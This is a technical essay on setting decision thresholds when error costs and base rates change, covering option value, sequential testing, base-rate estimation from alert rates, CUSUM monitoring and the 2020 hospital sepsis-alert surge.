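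Fixing sensitivity is the worst choice in this example. Requiring the model to find 90% of positives produces about 424 false positives per 10,000 cases at the 1% base rate. Van Calster and colleagues argue that such a requirement has no basis in decision theory, because the threshold needed to meet it depends on how well the model separates the classes, regardless of the costs. The RARE25 organisers used 90% sensitivity to compare detectors on equal terms, not to choose a threshold for use.

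The minimax rule is for an operator who knows nothing about the base rate. It picks the threshold with the smallest worst-case expected cost. For any fixed threshold, the expected cost per case changes linearly with the base rate, from $C_{FP}$ times the false positive rate when every case is negative to $C_{FN}$ times the miss rate when every case is positive. The worst case is smallest when these two costs are equal, which happens at a score of 2.1. The expected cost is then 1,820 at any base rate. This threshold could be sensible against an opponent who controls the mix of cases, but it is far too pessimistic when positives are rare, because it is the best threshold for a base rate of 63%.

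The operator usually knows at least a range for the base rate. If that range is 1% to 10%, plain minimax again gives a threshold of 3.0, because total cost is highest at 10%. A better rule is to minimise the largest regret, which is the extra cost compared with the best threshold for the true base rate. This gives a threshold of about 3.25, which costs about 30 more than the best threshold at either end of the range. At a base rate of 1%, it still costs 117, more than never acting, so a compromise threshold is a poor substitute for knowing the base rate.

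### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, counts false positives and false negatives equally. When positives are rare, it is high for almost any policy. When the base rate in the example falls from 10% to 1%, the accuracy of the detector with its unchanged threshold rises from 94.9% to 99.4%. At the 1% base rate, accuracy is 99.2% for the corrected threshold and 99.0% for never acting. Someone choosing by accuracy would therefore keep the unchanged threshold, even though it has the highest cost of the three.

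AUROC stays at 0.98 throughout because it depends only on how the detector ranks cases. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of the ovarian model's probabilities by 100 would not change its AUROC, but surgeons would then choose the less extensive operation even for women almost certain to have cancer. In their view, no AUROC value can show that a model is useful. They still recommend reporting AUROC as a measure of how well a model separates the classes, and they reject the common claim that it misleads when positives are rare.

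Both measures are nonetheless standard in machine learning. Flores, Schiff and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences, and AUROC at the third, which specialises in health.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical statisticians use a measure called net benefit, which includes costs. It is the true positives per case minus the false positives per case, with the false positives weighted by $C_{FP}/C_{FN}$. In the example at a 1% base rate, the net benefit per 10,000 cases is 14 true positives for the corrected threshold, 0 for never acting and −84 for the stale threshold.

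Decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, plots net benefit against the probability threshold for a model, for treating everyone, and for treating no one. For the ovarian tumour model, the relevant thresholds range from 5% to 40%. If the model's curve is highest throughout that range, clinicians can agree to use the model without agreeing on the costs.

A decision curve still applies to only one base rate. The validation data for the ovarian model came from women scheduled for surgery, 49% of whom had a malignant tumour. A clinic where malignancy is much rarer would need to correct the probabilities and then redraw the curve.

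*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) fixes the cost ratio and varies the base rate between a lower and an upper bound chosen by the user. For each base rate in that range, the method adjusts the model's probabilities with Bayes' rule, applies the threshold set by the cost ratio and calculates the net benefit. It then averages the results, weighting the log odds of the base rate uniformly. For a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, this puts about half the weight on base rates below 1 in 1,000. A uniform average over the base rate itself would put about 90% of the weight above 1 in 1,000.

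They show that if a model is calibrated, its AUROC is also an average over base rates, with weights determined by the model's own scores. AUROC can therefore average over different ranges of base rates for two models tested on the same data. In an example with intensive-care patients, a model that predicted deaths had a higher AUROC for African American patients than for white patients, yet its probabilities were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for white patients. The sample was too small to generalise from, but the example shows that a ranking measure can be higher for the group whose predicted probabilities are less reliable.

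The new score helps a buyer choose between models, but it does not protect an operator from a stale threshold, because it assumes someone corrects the probabilities at every base rate. Flores and colleagues acknowledge that the base rate in use may be uncertain or drift.

When an operator has to keep one threshold for a whole range of base rates, only the average base rate matters, because the expected cost of a fixed threshold is linear in the base rate. For the range from 1% to 10%, weighted uniformly in log odds, the average is 4%. The best single threshold for the two-bell-curve detector is then 3.33, with an expected cost of 106 per 10,000 cases at a 1% base rate and 668 at 10%.

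### Costs that nobody wants to price

Many people will object that no one can put a price on a death, so $C_{FP}$ and $C_{FN}$ do not exist for the decisions that matter most. Herzog (2016) reports in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions* that, in practice, health-care decision makers are indeed often unable or reluctant to state how they weigh benefits against harms.

Elkan notes that a cost can be lost time or the severity of an illness rather than money, and only the ratio of the two costs affects the decision. Nixon and colleagues make this ratio easier to judge by starting from the probability. They describe a woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, who has about a 6% chance of developing a symptomatic infection. Treating her now is right only if wrongly leaving her untreated is at least about 16 times (0.94/0.06) as bad as wrongly treating her. A doctor can judge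 that it is not that much worse without assigning a number to either harm, and Nixon and colleagues conclude that the woman should wait.

Every threshold implies a ratio between how bad a false positive is and how bad a miss is, even if nobody states it. Kaivanto and Steel work out the ratio implied by the convention in many sciences of accepting a 5% false positive rate. They consider a test whose scores form two bell curves, one for positive cases and one for negative cases, with means two standard deviations apart. At a base rate of 50%, the convention gives the best threshold if a false positive is 3.6 times as bad as a miss. At a base rate of 1%, it does so only if a miss is about 27 times as bad as a false positive. They add that people who follow the convention do not necessarily hold these values.

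An operator who leaves a threshold alone while the base rate falls therefore changes the implied ratio. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) makes this point about medical cut-offs carried from one population to another. In the two-bell-curve example, the operator began by treating a false positive as ten times worse than a miss. At a 1% base rate, 3.0 is the best threshold only if a false positive is slightly less bad than a miss.

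Some people hold that no number of correct actions can justify killing one innocent person. Taken literally, this makes $C_{FP}$ infinite, so a system with any chance of error should never act. People who accept some risk may still prefer a firm limit on wrongful deaths to a cost ratio, partly because a total cost does not reflect who bears the harm. This is a good reason to cap the false positive rate, but the operator can keep the cost rule too and use whichever threshold is stricter.

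The operator also does not need a precise ratio. If the true ratio in the example is 10 and the operator uses 5 or 20, the cost at a 1% base rate is 89 or 88 instead of 86. If the operator ignores the change in the base rate, the cost is 184. People who disagree about whether a false positive is twice or fifty times as bad as a miss can still agree that a threshold of 3.0 is now too low.

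## How irreversibility changes the choice between acting and waiting

The cost rule compares acting with not acting, as if the operator had to make a final choice now. Often the operator can also wait, look at the case again and then decide.

People may want extra caution about irreversible actions for two reasons. First, a mistake does more harm when nobody can repair it. The cost rule already covers this, because a larger $C_{FP}$ gives a higher threshold. Second, an irreversible action removes the chance to use information that arrives later. Economists call the value of keeping that chance "option value". It can justify waiting even when a mistaken irreversible action would do no more harm than a mistaken reversible one, and an operator who has only raised $C_{FP}$ has not yet accounted for it.

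In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein complains that irreversibility is poorly defined, since time runs one way and any loss is in a sense irreversible. A narrower test, suggested by option value, is whether acting now removes a choice that later information could improve.

### Option value in economics

The idea comes from a debate about whether to develop or preserve land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how a planner should decide when development is permanent. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model with two periods. The planner learns what preserved and developed land will be worth in the second period only when that period begins. Let $B_0$ and $B_1$ be the second-period benefits of preserved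 and developed land.

If the planner develops at once, the expected second-period benefit is $E[B_1]$, whatever the planner learns. If the planner preserves the land, the choice can wait until the benefits are known. Analysts commonly ignored this and replaced the unknown benefits with their averages, which Fisher admits he had done himself. The option value they left out is

$$E[\max(B_0, B_1)] - \max(E[B_0], E[B_1]) \ge 0$$

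Suppose preserved land will be worth 50 and developed land either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Either choice has an expected value of 50, but a planner who learns the value of developed land before choosing expects 75, so the option value is 25. Option value is never negative, and it does not depend on risk aversion.

Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year. He showed that people who expect to learn more before later choices should take a more reversible position now. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) found strong support for this in a laboratory experiment with investment decisions.

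Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to firms in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. Suppose a factory costs $900 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 this year, and next year the price will change permanently to either $140 or $60, with equal probability. At a discount rate of 10%, building now brings expected revenue with a present value of $1,100, for a profit of $200. If the firm waits a year, it builds only if the price rises, and its expected profit, discounted to today, is $291. Waiting is better by $91 even though building now is profitable on average.

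Irreversibility can have a large effect on when to act. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) reports simulations in which, under reasonable assumptions, a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the general condition that a firm should invest only when the cost of deferring exceeds the value of the information gained by waiting.

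### A two-step example

Suppose that acting on a true target gains 100, acting on a false one loses 400, and doing nothing gains and loses nothing. The operator can also wait for a second look, which costs 5 in delay. The second look flags 90% of true targets and 5% of false ones, and its errors are independent of the evidence so far. After waiting, the operator acts only if the second look flags the case. If *p* is the current probability that the target is true, the expected values are:

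- acting now: $100p - 400(1-p) = 500p - 400$
- waiting: $-5 + 90p - 20(1-p) = 110p - 25$
- doing nothing: 0

If waiting is impossible, the operator should act when the probability that the target is true is above 0.80. If waiting is possible, the operator should act at once only above 0.96, wait between 0.23 and 0.96, and do nothing below 0.23. At 0.90, for example, acting now gains 50 on average, while waiting for a second look gains 74. The second look misses some true targets, but it reduces the expected loss from false ones from 40 to 2.

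To see how much of this comes from irreversibility, suppose the operator could act at once and fully undo the action if the second look did not flag the case. Acting first would then avoid the cost of delay and be worth $110p - 20$, always 5 more than waiting. The operator should act immediately on any case above 0.18. The gain of 100 and the loss of 400 are the same as before, so the ability to undo the action accounts for the whole move from 0.96 to 0.18. (This assumes that a false action does no harm before the operator undoes it.)

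Waiting is justified only if the information gained is worth more than the loss from delay. At 0.97, the second look is worth 1.7 to an operator who has already decided to wait, but the delay causes a loss of 5, so it is better to act at once. Economists have used "option value" for both the value of the information and the net advantage of being able to wait. Fisher argues that the two are formally equivalent, while Traeger (2014) distinguishes them in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. They differ in this example because delay causes a loss. At 0.90, the information is worth 29 and the option to wait is worth 24.

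If the base rate drops from 10% to 1.1%, the prior odds fall tenfold, so the same evidence gives each case a tenth of its former posterior odds.

| Probability before | Best choice before | Probability after | Best choice after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.997 | Act | 0.97 | Act |
| 0.97 | Act | 0.76 | Wait |
| 0.80 | Wait | 0.29 | Wait |
| 0.50 | Wait | 0.09 | Do nothing |

For the case whose probability falls from 0.97 to 0.76, acting now loses 18 on average, while waiting gains 59. An operator who misses the shift acts anyway and ends up 77 worse off on average than by waiting. If the operator corrects the probability but considers only acting or dropping the case, they avoid the loss but miss the gain of 59 from waiting.

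A lower base rate can also remove the reason to wait for a second look. If a case's probability has dropped from 0.50 to 0.09, a flag from the second look would raise it only to 0.64. That is still too low to justify acting, so the second look couldn't change the decision.

### Wald's sequential test

An operator may be able to make many observations before deciding. During the Second World War, the US government's Statistical Research Group at Columbia University faced the problem of when to stop testing. The statistician Abraham Wald solved it with the sequential probability ratio test, described in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945, reprinted 1992). After each observation, the tester updates the likelihood ratio for all the evidence so far. The tester declares a positive if the ratio rises above an upper boundary, declares a negative if it falls below a lower boundary,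 and otherwise takes another observation.

Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates at least as low as those of the sequential probability ratio test needs fewer observations on average. In *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (1949), Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick extended the analysis to choices among several actions, with costs for sampling and for acting wrongly. Kenneth Arrow later worked on land preservation.

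A tester can set Wald's boundaries from target error rates without knowing the base rate. For a false positive rate of 1% and a miss rate of 5%, the upper boundary is about 95. The error rates hold at any base rate, but the predictive value of a positive result still falls when the base rate falls, as it did for a single flag with a likelihood ratio of 95.

QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem*, an online economics lecture, instead derives the boundaries from costs. Let *c* be the cost of one more observation and $p'$ the probability after it. The lowest expected cost from here on is

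$$J(p) = \min\{\,p\,C_{FN},\ (1-p)\,C_{FP},\ c + E[J(p')]\,\}$$

The three terms are the losses from declaring a negative, declaring a positive and looking again. The solution has a lower and an upper cutoff on the probability, and neither depends on the base rate. To convert the cutoffs into boundaries on the likelihood ratio, the tester divides the odds at each cutoff by the prior odds, which come from the base rate.

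In QuantEcon's main example, each error costs 25 and each observation costs 1.25, which gives probability cutoffs of 0.26 and 0.79. At a base rate of 50%, the boundaries on the likelihood ratio are 0.34 and 3.85. If the prior odds fall tenfold, to a base rate of 9%, the boundaries should rise to 3.4 and 38.5. A tester who keeps the old boundaries could declare a positive at a probability of only 28%. The tester should not take any observations at this base rate, because 9% is already below the lower cutoff.

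The costs determine the width of the region for further testing. When QuantEcon doubles the cost of a false positive to 50, the upper cutoff rises to 0.90 and the false positive rate falls from 18% to 7%. The miss rate rises from 9.5% to 13.6%, and the average number of observations for a true positive rises from 3.8 to 5.7. Doubling the cost of an observation instead cuts the average number of observations from 3.3 to 1.5. Once an observation costs about 4.2, the region disappears and the ordinary cost threshold applies.

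### When waiting is dangerous or useless

Inaction can be irreversible too. An air-defence crew that holds fire to check a radar track again may lose its only chance to intercept if the track is an incoming missile. In climate policy, both acting and waiting have irreversible effects, since a power company cannot recover the money it spends on cleaner equipment, and the carbon dioxide it emits while it waits stays in the atmosphere for a very long time.

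If a true target in the two-step example has a 50% chance of striking or escaping during the second look, the operator should act at once above 0.86 and wait only between 0.38 and 0.86. If that chance is more than 87.5%, waiting is never best, and the threshold for acting returns to 0.80.

So the danger of delay can remove the extra caution that option value adds, but it does not by itself justify acting below 0.80. The stakes would have to change too. For example, if stopping a true missile is worth 4,000 instead of 100, the cost rule gives a threshold of 0.09. A crew might reasonably fire at that probability because of the damage a missile does, but it would still need a good estimate of how common missiles are.

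Waiting is also pointless if the operator learns nothing from it, for example by rerunning the same software on the same data. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis treats the opportunity to learn as a separate condition for option value, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. A second look with the same weaknesses as the first may provide much less information than its tested error rates suggest, as with the repeat antigen tests in the workplace programme. If the second look in our example wrongly flagged 50% of false targets instead of 5%, the range for waiting would shrink to between 0.71 and 0.93.

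The usual argument for waiting fails when an operator can learn more only by making an irreversible commitment, because the operator would know no more next year than now. Drilling a well to find out whether there is oil is an example. Charlier studies projects of this kind in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*.

### Whether better information always favours caution

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, examined how the prospect of learning more later affects a choice made now. For an all-or-nothing irreversible act, such as firing a missile or deleting the only copy of a file, that prospect favors waiting, as intuition suggests. Later information cannot change the value of acting now, because the act cannot be undone, and it can only raise the value of waiting. If the second look in our example were perfect, the range for waiting would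 widen to between 0.05 and 0.99.

For choices of degree, Epstein showed that the prospect of better information can favor either less or more irreversible action now. In one of his examples, a person divides wealth between spending and saving over three periods. Spending is irreversible. The return on savings in the second period is uncertain, but the saver will learn something about it before deciding how much to save then. Better information makes it more useful to have money left then, but it also makes the saver better off in future, which is a reason to spend more today. In Epstein's model, the saver spends less now if relative risk aversion (a measure of how strongly a person dislikes proportional risks to wealth) is below 1, and more if it is above 1. The effect is similarly ambiguous for a firm that must order machinery before it hires workers.

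Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, trace the classical result to the extreme assumption that reversal is either free or impossible. They replace this assumption with smoothly rising costs in an example where a forest owner decides how many trees to cut. Whether the owner should cut fewer trees when better information is coming then depends on how the curvature of the cost function changes, which few operators could know.

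A bank deciding how many suspicious accounts to close this week may be in the same position if it can reopen accounts at a cost that rises with the number reopened. Expecting better data next month does not determine whether it should close more or fewer now. Epstein's all-or-nothing result still favours waiting for each account whose closure would be final, provided that the bank can treat the accounts separately.

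### Actions that destroy the evidence of their own errors

So far we have assumed that the operator knows the current probability. To keep it accurate, the operator must learn which past decisions were right, but a decision can affect whether anyone finds out. Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. For example, a lender sees whether the people it lent to repay, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid.

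An irreversible action can make it impossible to find out whether the judgment behind it was right. If software deletes the only copy of a file it classed as junk, nobody can open the file to check. If a doctor treats a patient who then stays well, the treatment may have worked or the patient may never have been ill. Other irreversible actions leave evidence. Investigators can identify an aircraft from its wreckage after it is shot down, and a pathologist can examine tissue that a surgeon has removed.

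A fall in the base rate can go unnoticed when the evidence disappears. Suppose the operator in the two-step example acts on 1,000 cases to which the system assigns a probability of 0.97. At the old base rate, about 30 of these actions are mistakes. After the prior odds fall tenfold, about 236 are mistakes, but the log still contains 1,000 actions and no known errors. If developers then retrain the system on its own log and count every action as a true positive, they will reinforce the outdated base rate.

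One remedy is to hold back a random sample of the cases that the system would otherwise act on. If the operator sends 50 of the 1,000 for a second look before acting, this adds a loss of about 3.3 per case at the old base rate. The second look should flag about 44 of the 50 at that rate. After the base rate falls, it would flag about 35, a drop that chance alone would rarely produce. The threshold of 0.96 reflects only a second look's value for the case at hand, not what it reveals about later cases.

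## Detecting and estimating a change in the base rate during operation

Reviewing a random sample of cases estimates the base rate directly, but reviews take time and some true labels never arrive. But the operator always knows what share of cases the detector flags, and can estimate the base rate from that share if the detector's error rates haven't changed.

### From the alert rate to the base rate

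Let *a* be the alert rate, the share of all cases that the system flags. Let *s* be the sensitivity, *f* the false positive rate and *b* the base rate. Flags on positives make up *sb* of all cases and flags on negatives make up *f*(1 − *b*), so

$$a = sb + f(1-b) = f + b(s-f)$$

Solving for the base rate gives

$$b = \frac{a - f}{s - f}$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence. At a base rate of 1%, the detector with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate flags 1.94% of cases, nearly twice the share that are positive. The formula divides 0.94 by 94, which gives the correct rate of 1%.

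The accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the error rates used to compute it. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, applies the estimator to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) had a positive rapid HIV test. In a separate validation study, the test had a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with almost no HIV and with a prevalence well above 5%. About 80% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity, which the validation study measured on only 32 uninfected people.

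Rare positives make this problem much worse, because the formula then subtracts two nearly equal numbers. Suppose the detector's false positive rate is 1.2%, but the operator believes it is 1%. At a true base rate of 10%, the estimate is 10.2%, only slightly too high, but at a true base rate of 0.1%, the estimate is 0.31%, about three times the true value.

Chance variation in the number of flags adds to the error even if the operator knows both error rates exactly. With 10,000 cases at a base rate of 0.1%, the standard error is 0.11 percentage points, which is larger than the base rate. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the base rate takes more than a million cases. The estimate can be negative if the system flags fewer cases than the assumed false positive rate would produce if every case were negative. With a large sample, a negative estimate is a warning that the assumed error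 rates are wrong.

### Several classes and full scores

Many systems sort cases into more than two classes. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend the same reasoning to any number of them, in a method they call black box shift estimation. From labelled test data, the operator builds a confusion matrix *C*, whose entries give the probability that the classifier outputs class *i* when the true class is *j*. If $\mu_y$ lists the true shares of the classes in new data and $\mu_{\hat{y}}$ lists the shares that the classifier outputs, then

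$$\mu_{\hat{y}} = C\mu_y \quad\text{and so}\quad \mu_y = C^{-1}\mu_{\hat{y}}$$

With two classes, this is the Rogan-Gladen formula. The classifier can be biased or badly calibrated, because the matrix accounts for its errors. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia model that flags 0.1% of patients in August, which matches the true rate, and 5% in January. They suspect the true January rate is above 5%. If the model finds half of all cases, its false positives in August must have equalled the cases it missed, and the formula gives a January rate of about 10%.

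The method requires each class to look as it did before, every current class to appear in the test data, and the matrix to be invertible. A barely invertible matrix is also dangerous because inversion can amplify slight errors, as *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns. For a weak detector with 30% sensitivity and a 20% false positive rate, a one-percentage-point error in the alert rate becomes a ten-point error in the estimated base rate.

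A flag also discards information, because a score just above the threshold counts the same as a very high one. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, proposed a method that uses the full probabilities. It is a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general technique for estimating quantities when some of the data are hidden, which here are the true labels. It works as follows:

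1. Start with the base rate from the training data as the first guess.
2. Use Bayes' rule to adjust every new case's probability to the current guess.
3. Average the adjusted probabilities, and take the average as the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Suppose our detector was calibrated at a base rate of 10% and now flags 1.94% of cases. Using only the flags, EM's successive estimates of the base rate are 10%, 2.3%, 1.5%, 1.2% and 1.1%, and they settle at 1.0%, as the Rogan-Gladen formula also gives. EM is usually more precise than the formula when it uses the full scores. When Saerens and colleagues trained neural networks on equal numbers of two classes and tested them on data with 10% positives, EM gave an average estimate of 14.7% and the confusion matrix gave 18.1%. *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift* (Tasche,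 2019) compared several methods in simulations. Basic confusion-matrix methods gave the widest confidence intervals, and maximum likelihood, which EM computes, gave some of the narrowest. More accurate classifiers narrowed the intervals further.

EM depends on the model's probabilities being calibrated before the shift. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested EM on Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to user-supplied options. On a hate-speech dataset, Jev's average calibration error was about 28 percentage points before any shift. Under simulated shifts, EM reduced the error by only 1.8 points, while recalibration on labelled data reduced it far more.

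### The same alert rate with two explanations

All these methods assume that only the base rate has changed, and the alert rate alone is not enough to confirm this. Suppose the detector's alert rate rises from 1.94% to 2.9%. The base rate may have doubled from 1% to about 2%, in which case 66% of alerts are true, up from 49%. The false positive rate may instead have doubled from 1% to about 2%, in which case only 33% are true.

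If the base rate has doubled, the operator should lower the threshold, because each case needs only about half as much evidence as before. If negatives have instead started to look more like positives, the operator should raise the threshold, because a given score is now weaker evidence. The Rogan-Gladen formula with the old error rates gives a base rate of 2% in both situations, so an operator who trusts it when the false positive rate has doubled will lower the threshold and produce even more false positives.

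Lipton and colleagues state that estimating the new base rate requires an assumption about what has stayed the same. They also derive a test for a shift, which compares the classifier's outputs before and after the suspected change. A significant result indicates a change in the base rate only if the inputs for positives and for negatives each have the same distribution as before.

The full set of scores can help to distinguish between the explanations. In the two-bell-curve detector, negatives are centred on 0 and positives on 3. If the base rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the share of cases scoring above 2 rises by 26% and the share scoring above 3 rises by 79%. If the negatives' scores instead drift upwards enough to produce the same rise above 2, the share above 3 rises by only 11%. However, a new kind of negative whose scores are distributed exactly like those of positives would be indistinguishable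 from a rise in the base rate using scores alone.

Checking a random sample of alerts works in that case too. Among 40 alerts, reviewers should find about 26 true ones if the base rate has doubled and about 13 if the false positive rate has doubled instead, a difference that random variation would rarely obscure. The effort is small compared with the harm of moving the threshold the wrong way, provided that someone can still determine which of those alerts were true.

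### Hospital sepsis alerts in spring 2020

Many American hospitals use a model from the health-records company Epic to warn staff about patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts before and after COVID-19 arrived. The share of patients with alerts each day rose from 9% (953 of 10,159) three weeks before the first case to 21% (1,363 of 6,634) three weeks after.

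Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which explains part of the increase. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts would amount to only 14% of the smaller total. The other 410 alerts a day must have another cause.

The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, after nurses complained that there were too many. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021), a letter to a medical journal, calls the alerts spurious and says the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of its authors chaired the hospital committee that decided on the pause. On this account, the false positive rate had risen because many feverish patients now had a virus instead of a bacterial infection.

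Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their counts cannot confirm this. Some of the extra alerts may well have been correct. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, found sepsis associated with the coronavirus in 28.2% of hospital stays with a positive COVID-19 test at five Massachusetts hospitals. Whether these patients count as positives depends on the definition. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals had designed many of their sepsis procedures for bacterial infection, so even a correct alert could lead staff to the wrong response.

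A rise in the base rate seems unlikely to explain the whole increase. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports 62% sensitivity and 87.6% specificity for a different sepsis model, at a base rate of 3.3%. At those error rates, doubling the base rate would raise the share of patients flagged only from 14.0% to 15.7%, and doubling the share flagged would require a base rate of about 32%. The alert rate of a detector this weak responds little to the base rate, though the Epic model's error rates may have been quite different.

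Michigan did not need to settle the cause before pausing the alerts, because staff could still examine patients and could turn the alerts back on later. But the pause came three to four weeks after the hospital's first COVID-19 admission, and the data suggest that monitoring could have given an earlier warning. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with alerts had stayed between 8.5% and 9.6% for nine weeks, then reached 10.6% in the week after that of the first case. Because there were fewer patients that week, the number of alerts per day was still in its usual range, so an operator who tracked only the count would have noticed the change later.

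### CUSUM and the price of delay

An operator who compares each week's alert rate with the usual range will catch large changes but can miss small, lasting ones. The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, adds up weak evidence over time. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe how it works. For each observation, the operator calculates the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, the probability of that observation after the suspected change divided by its probability before. The operator adds this to a running total and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

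$$W_n = \max(0,\ W_{n-1} + \ell_n), \quad W_0 = 0$$

When the total reaches a limit *h*, the procedure raises an alarm.

Suppose the operator wants to detect a fall in the base rate from 1% to 0.1%, which would lower our detector's alert rate from 1.94% to 1.09%. Each unflagged case adds 0.0086 to the total and each flag subtracts 0.57. Before the change, flags are frequent enough to keep pulling the total back towards zero. After it, the total rises by an average of 0.0022 per case until it reaches the limit. The total is reset to zero whenever it falls below zero, because otherwise a long period without a change would build up a large negative total that evidence of a real change would first have to cancel.

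A higher limit means fewer false alarms and a longer delay. If the operator accepts at most one false alarm per 1/α cases on average, a limit of |ln α| is sufficient, and the delay when false alarms are rare is roughly

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{|\ln \alpha|}{D}$$

where *D* is the average rise in the total per case after the change. The next table applies this to our detector with at most one false alarm per 100,000 cases, assuming that every flag triggers an irreversible action.

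| Change | Alert rate | Delay in cases | Actions during the delay | Mistaken actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate falls from 10% to 1% | 10.4% to 1.94% | 206 | 4 | 2 |
| Base rate falls from 1% to 0.1% | 1.94% to 1.09% | 5,200 | 57 | 52 |
| False positive rate rises from 1% to 2% | 1.94% to 2.93% | 5,200 | 151 | 102 |

When the base rate falls to 0.1%, the number of mistaken actions over 5,200 cases barely changes, but the number of correct actions drops from about 49 to 5, so most of the benefit that justified the mistakes is lost. If the false positive rate doubles instead, the number of mistaken actions also doubles.

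The limit of |ln α| is higher than necessary. For the fall to 0.1%, roughly half that limit would keep false alarms to about one per 100,000 cases, and the delay would be closer to 2,000 cases, with about 21 mistaken actions. For a fall from 0.1% to 0.01%, the alert rate hardly changes, and the formula gives a delay of over 300,000 cases. That is longer than the time between false alarms, so an alarm would be almost no evidence that the base rate had fallen.

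The delay is measured in cases, so a system that processes cases faster reaches the alarm sooner but has taken just as many mistaken actions by then. Lowering the limit makes sense if a false alarm leads only to a short pause, which does far less harm than an irreversible mistake.

*Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues), a study led by FDA researchers, measured the same trade-off for a performance score that drops from 0.86 to 0.83 and varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.05. The most sensitive setting took 26.5 days on average to detect the drop and gave a false alarm every 404 days. The strictest took 424 days and gave a false alarm every 62,519 days. The study also tested CUSUM on a mammography model whose specificity changed from 83.7% to 87.6% when the researchers applied a noise filter to the images. With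 100 examinations a day, one setting detected the change in about four days. The researchers monitored specificity because there were too few cancers to monitor sensitivity.

CUSUM also needs a stable initial period to establish the normal level. If the base rate has already changed by the time the system goes into use, the operator will record the wrong level as normal.

### Late labels and formal monitoring

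Monitoring the share of alerts that are correct would avoid most of the ambiguity, but it requires labels. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases a day and the label for each case arrives 30 days later. If the base rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the system will take about 330 actions before the first label from the new period arrives, and about 300 of them will be mistaken. Unlabelled alert rates are therefore useful as an early warning, and labels can later show what caused the change. Finding the cause is harder when the system's own actions prevent some labels from being observed, which is known as the selective labels problem.

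Dolin and colleagues argue that monitoring of medical AI after deployment is too often manual, sporadic and reactive, and that patients may already have been harmed by the time clinicians notice a decline. They want hospitals to use statistical tests with stated error rates. A hospital would first test whether the data have changed. If they have, it would test whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. It would then look for the groups of patients most affected, collect labels for them and recalibrate the model.

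This proposal is strong because it requires someone to decide beforehand how large a drop matters and how many false alarms are acceptable. Its usefulness for base-rate shifts depends on the performance measure, which Dolin and colleagues leave to the user, giving accuracy as an example. Net benefit would be a better choice, because accuracy can rise when the base rate falls, so a test for a drop in accuracy could miss the shift.

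A test that finds no significant change is also weak evidence of stability when positives are rare. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that labels are often late, costly or unavailable, and they list testing with few labels as an open problem. A hospital that runs 100 tests at once, each with a 5% false alarm rate, should expect about five false alarms even if nothing has changed. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that control false alarms across many tests.

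### People who change the base rate on purpose

People may also change the base rate because they gain from doing so. In the *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, Finlayson and colleagues cite a study of new US billing codes and payment categories for sepsis. Recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while reported mortality among patients with sepsis fell. This drop suggests that hospitals had begun applying the label to milder cases. If so, the positive cases no longer resembled the earlier ones, and correcting for the base rate alone would be wrong.

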